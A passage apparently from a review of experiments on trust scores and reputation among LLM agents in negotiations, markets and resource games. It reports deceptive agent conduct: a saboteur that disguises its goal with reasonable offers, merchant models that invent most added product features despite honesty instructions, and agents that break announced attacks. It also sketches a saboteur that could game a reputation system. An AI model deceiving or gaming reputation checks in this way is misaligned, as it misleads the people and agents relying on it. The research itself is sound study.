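| Two hard bargainers, beta system | 45.5 | 49.0 | 50.5 |
| Two hard bargainers, rubric | 41.0 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| Two hard bargainers, free judgement | 46.5 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

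In the replay test, where scores were the same with and without guidance, guidance raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points when there was one hard bargainer. The average increase was 25.0 points, compared with 25.8 when agents also formed their scores under guidance, so nearly all the benefit came from using the scores better. With two hard bargainers, the increases in the replay test were only 3.5 to 8.0 points and could be due to chance.

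Sarker and colleagues call the unused value the trust-agreement gap. It is the difference between the agreement rate a model reaches and the highest rate it could reach with the same trust scores and the best possible instructions. Nobody can try every instruction, so the replay test gives only a minimum for the gap. For free judgement with one hard bargainer, the gap is at least 16.5 points (61.5 − 45.0), or 30% of the games that had ended without a deal.

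The beta system's 30.5-point gap looks especially large because its agents started 10 points below agents with no trust scores. The replay group gained 20.5 points compared with agents without scores.

### Would the guidance work with meaningless scores?

The guidance contained useful bargaining advice, so it might have helped agents regardless of the scores. To check this, the researchers gave agents the same guidance with every score either fixed at 0.5 or randomized before each game.

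With one hard bargainer, Grok agents reached a deal in 45.5% of games without trust, 49.0% with fixed scores and 55.5% with random scores. Both increases over the no-trust rate could be due to chance. Real scores from free judgement gave 68.5%, clearly better than fixed or random scores, so the scores helped in a way that the advice alone did not.

How much the trust scores themselves contributed is less certain. Agents given random scores with guidance did 10 points better than agents with no trust scores, so the guidance may account for part of the 23-point gain from free judgement. With the rubric, the guided agents did only 2.5 points better than those with random scores.

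### How one honest refusal sinks a deal

The saboteur cannot block a deal alone. Suppose SkyDrop proposes a deal that would benefit all four honest parties. The privacy coalition and the couriers' guild accept, and the aviation board refuses. If the transport department accepts, the deal passes with four votes. If it refuses in the hope of better terms, the deal fails.

Most failed games included a near miss of this kind. In the main setting, it happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's. The honest party that refused had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases did it notice that the saboteur's refusal made its own vote decisive. One agent correctly predicted that the distrusted party would refuse, then concluded that the deal would fail regardless of its own vote, even though a deal can survive one refusal.

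Holding out can be reasonable if the chance of a better deal is high enough. Suppose a hard bargainer would get 77 points from the current offer, 92 from one it prefers and 67 if the talks fail. If it refuses the current offer and has probability q of getting the better deal, its expected score is 92q + 67(1 − q), which exceeds 77 only when q is above 0.4. A party that expects the saboteur to refuse everything should usually estimate a lower q, because the better deal would then need every other party's agreement.

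If honest parties become slightly more willing to accept proposals, many more can pass. If the saboteur always refuses and each of the three other voters accepts with probability v, an honest party's proposal passes with probability v³. With one hard bargainer present, Grok agents using free judgement passed 16.7% of the honest proposals that would have benefited every honest party. With guidance, they passed 30.2%. In this simple model, that corresponds to v rising from 0.55 to 0.67.

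Guidance also led agents to make more proposals designed to pass without the saboteur's vote. Among the proposals whose reasoning the researchers analysed, these made up at most 13% when agents had no trust scores, 19% to 37% with scores alone, and 41% to 52% with guidance.

Expelling the saboteur would not necessarily help. If a deal still needed four votes, the four honest parties would have to agree unanimously, as they already do when the saboteur always refuses. Lowering the requirement to three of the four votes would help them more, because one hard bargainer could no longer block a deal.

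Low trust could also lead agents to refuse good offers. A voter knows how many points a deal is worth to it, and an accepted deal is final, so the value does not depend on who proposed it. Yet one agent wrote that low trust in the proposer made a deal "objectively bad for me". Agents accepted 15% to 28% of the saboteur's offers that were better for the voter than no deal, compared with 48% to 60% of such offers from honest parties. A distrusted saboteur can therefore make a reasonable offer to hide its goal, with less risk that the offer will pass.

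### Why better trust helped Gemini less

With free judgement, Gemini identified the saboteur more often than Grok did, but its deal rate improved less. In the main setting, Gemini agents reached a deal in 47.0% of games both without trust scores and with free judgement and guidance. With one hard bargainer, their rate rose from 36.5% to 52.5%, a 16-point gain compared with 23 points for Grok. Most of Gemini's increase appeared with trust scores alone, though that part of the gain could be due to chance.

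The models' private reasoning suggests why. When a Gemini agent cast the deciding refusal, it ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74% to 94% of cases, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok. The guidance had little effect on Gemini's agreement rate, so it revealed no gap, but different instructions might have worked better.

Another experiment suggests that better detection does not guarantee more deals. In the main setting, Sarker and colleagues started Grok's trust scores at either 0.1 or 0.9. The lower start improved detection by 14 percentage points but did not clearly change the agreement rate.

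Other models did not need trust scores to reach deals. Without them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of games in the main setting, and almost none of its deals left a party worse off than having no deal. Its hard bargainers refused fewer acceptable offers than Gemini's or Grok's. Identifying the saboteur may add little when the group is already willing to settle.

How often honest agents identified the saboteur also depended on the saboteur's model. With free judgement and guidance, they identified a Gemini saboteur 97% to 99% of the time and a Grok saboteur 89% to 96%. A saboteur that is harder to identify can succeed without blocking more deals itself if it leaves honest parties unsure whose refusals to discount.

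### Reputation where agents gossip, complain or make threats

Sarker and colleagues' agents judged one another from an accurate public record and could not leave the negotiation. Other experiments have used different sources of reputation. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which agents gossip and can cut ties. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies online merchants whose ratings depend on complaints. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that announce whom they will attack.

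| Study | Source of reputation | Protection against false reports | Can agents drop a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarker and colleagues | Each party's reading of the public record | Parties do not share their trust scores | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Direct experience and gossip | Listeners rate how credible each report is | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Customers' complaints | The platform ignores a normal level of complaints | Merchants cannot, but buyers can choose another listing |
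| Bhandary and colleagues | A program's comparison of announcements and attacks | Agents cannot change the record | No |

### RepuNet and gossip

Ren and colleagues had 20 agents based on GPT-4o mini play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two other social dilemmas. After meeting a partner, an agent describes the partner's reputation in words, gives it a score from −1 to 1 and decides whether to keep the connection. It can also tell a third agent what happened. If that agent already knows the partner, it can cut its own connection to the partner after hearing the report.

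The table gives the average share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| System | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 0.93 ± 0.04 |
| Reputation only | 0.90 ± 0.04 |
| Gossip only | 0.46 ± 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.09 ± 0.07 |

Reputation made a large difference, but adding gossip helped so little that the improvement could be due to chance. The system also asked agents to assess their own trustworthiness and willingness to help, which may have encouraged them to cooperate, and the researchers had told half of the agents to be altruistic. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contrasts this design with groups of only self-interested agents, which have to develop cooperation without such help.

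A RepuNet listener judges a report by the speaker's reputation and by how much past gossip the listener has found unreliable. The experiment hardly tested this protection, because no agent had instructions to spread false reports, and about 90% of the gossip was positive in the scenario where the researchers measured its tone.

A simulation in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) included agents that gave honest agents the lowest possible rating. This did almost no harm until the slanderers approached half of the group, when the system wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents. In RepuNet, a minority of liars could still do harm, because a listener who has heard only one report about a stranger has nothing to check it against.

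Cutting ties with a bad partner protects an agent but also stops it from learning more about that partner. In the same simulation, the system caught liars almost perfectly when it kept sending some requests to agents with low ratings, because those requests produced further evidence. RepuNet agents that cut a connection can still hear gossip, but they depend on other agents' accounts.

### Merchants, complaints and a penalty

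In Yang and colleagues' market, language models write product listings and compete for sales. Even when told to be honest, the models invented 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure. The platform cannot check the products and receives only complaints, some of them sent by mistake by satisfied customers.

The platform lowers a merchant's rating by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

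- D is the share of customers who complain.
- τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints, set at about 0.075.
- r is the merchant's current rating, from 0 to 1.
- λ is about 3.6 and makes the penalty larger for highly rated merchants, whose claims buyers check less carefully.
- c sets the overall strength.

An honest merchant with 5% mistaken complaints receives no penalty. If a merchant's complaint rate is 17.5%, the excess is 0.10, and the penalty is 0.46c at the highest rating and 0.28c at a rating of 0.5. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under a beta reputation system, which has no allowance for mistakes.

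The allowance works against random errors, but it could not detect an organised campaign. If a rival's false complaints pushed an honest merchant's rate to 17.5%, the merchant would receive the same penalty as a liar.

As in the negotiations, the information alone had little effect on behaviour. The penalty barely reduced invented features until the researchers used a note, triggered by a fall in the merchant's rating, to instruct the model to reconsider the possible cause. When the models kept this note in memory, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Explaining the penalty in every round worked much less well, leaving the share near 50%. Advice may therefore need the right timing as well as the right information.

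### Announced attacks

Bhandary and colleagues placed 20 agents based on GPT-5 mini in a network where each could attack its neighbours and seize their industry. Industry and weapons used up a shared natural resource, and everyone lost if the resource ran out. In some versions, each agent announced whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom.

Agents broke 44% of their announcements when they had not been given permission to lie and 65% when they had. They mostly did this by threatening an attack and then either not attacking or attacking someone else. They promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of cases. The researchers count every broken announcement as a lie, although some agents may have changed their plans as the game developed.

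A reputation record can help a group survive without making its members more honest. When agents could see how often each neighbour had kept its word, they broke about as many announcements as before, but they broke promises of peace less often. The share of games in which the shared resource ran out fell from 13% to zero. Agents could not drop an unreliable neighbour, so they could use the record only to decide how to prepare and whom to attack.

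### What prompting leaves untested

The agents in all four experiments followed prompts. Their stored scores and memories changed, but the researchers did not use reinforcement learning to train the models to use them. The trust-agreement gap therefore reflects how particular models responded to particular instructions. The experiments don't show whether agents trained over many negotiations would learn to use trust on their own, or how large the gap would be after such training.

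Rewarding agents only for reaching agreement could also teach them to accept bad deals. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal in 99.5% of games in the main setting, but 67.8% of its deals left someone who had accepted worse off than if the talks had failed. Training would have to reward what each party gains from a deal as well as reaching one.

The saboteur did not learn either. Sarker and colleagues tested one saboteur at a time, with fixed instructions, and suggest that later work use several saboteurs and ones that adapt. A saboteur trained against the beta system might learn to help on minor points and obstruct only when another party was also likely to refuse. If it performed three positive acts for every negative one in each game, trust in it would approach 8.5/12, or 0.71, not far below the 0.75 to 0.80 that honest parties averaged.
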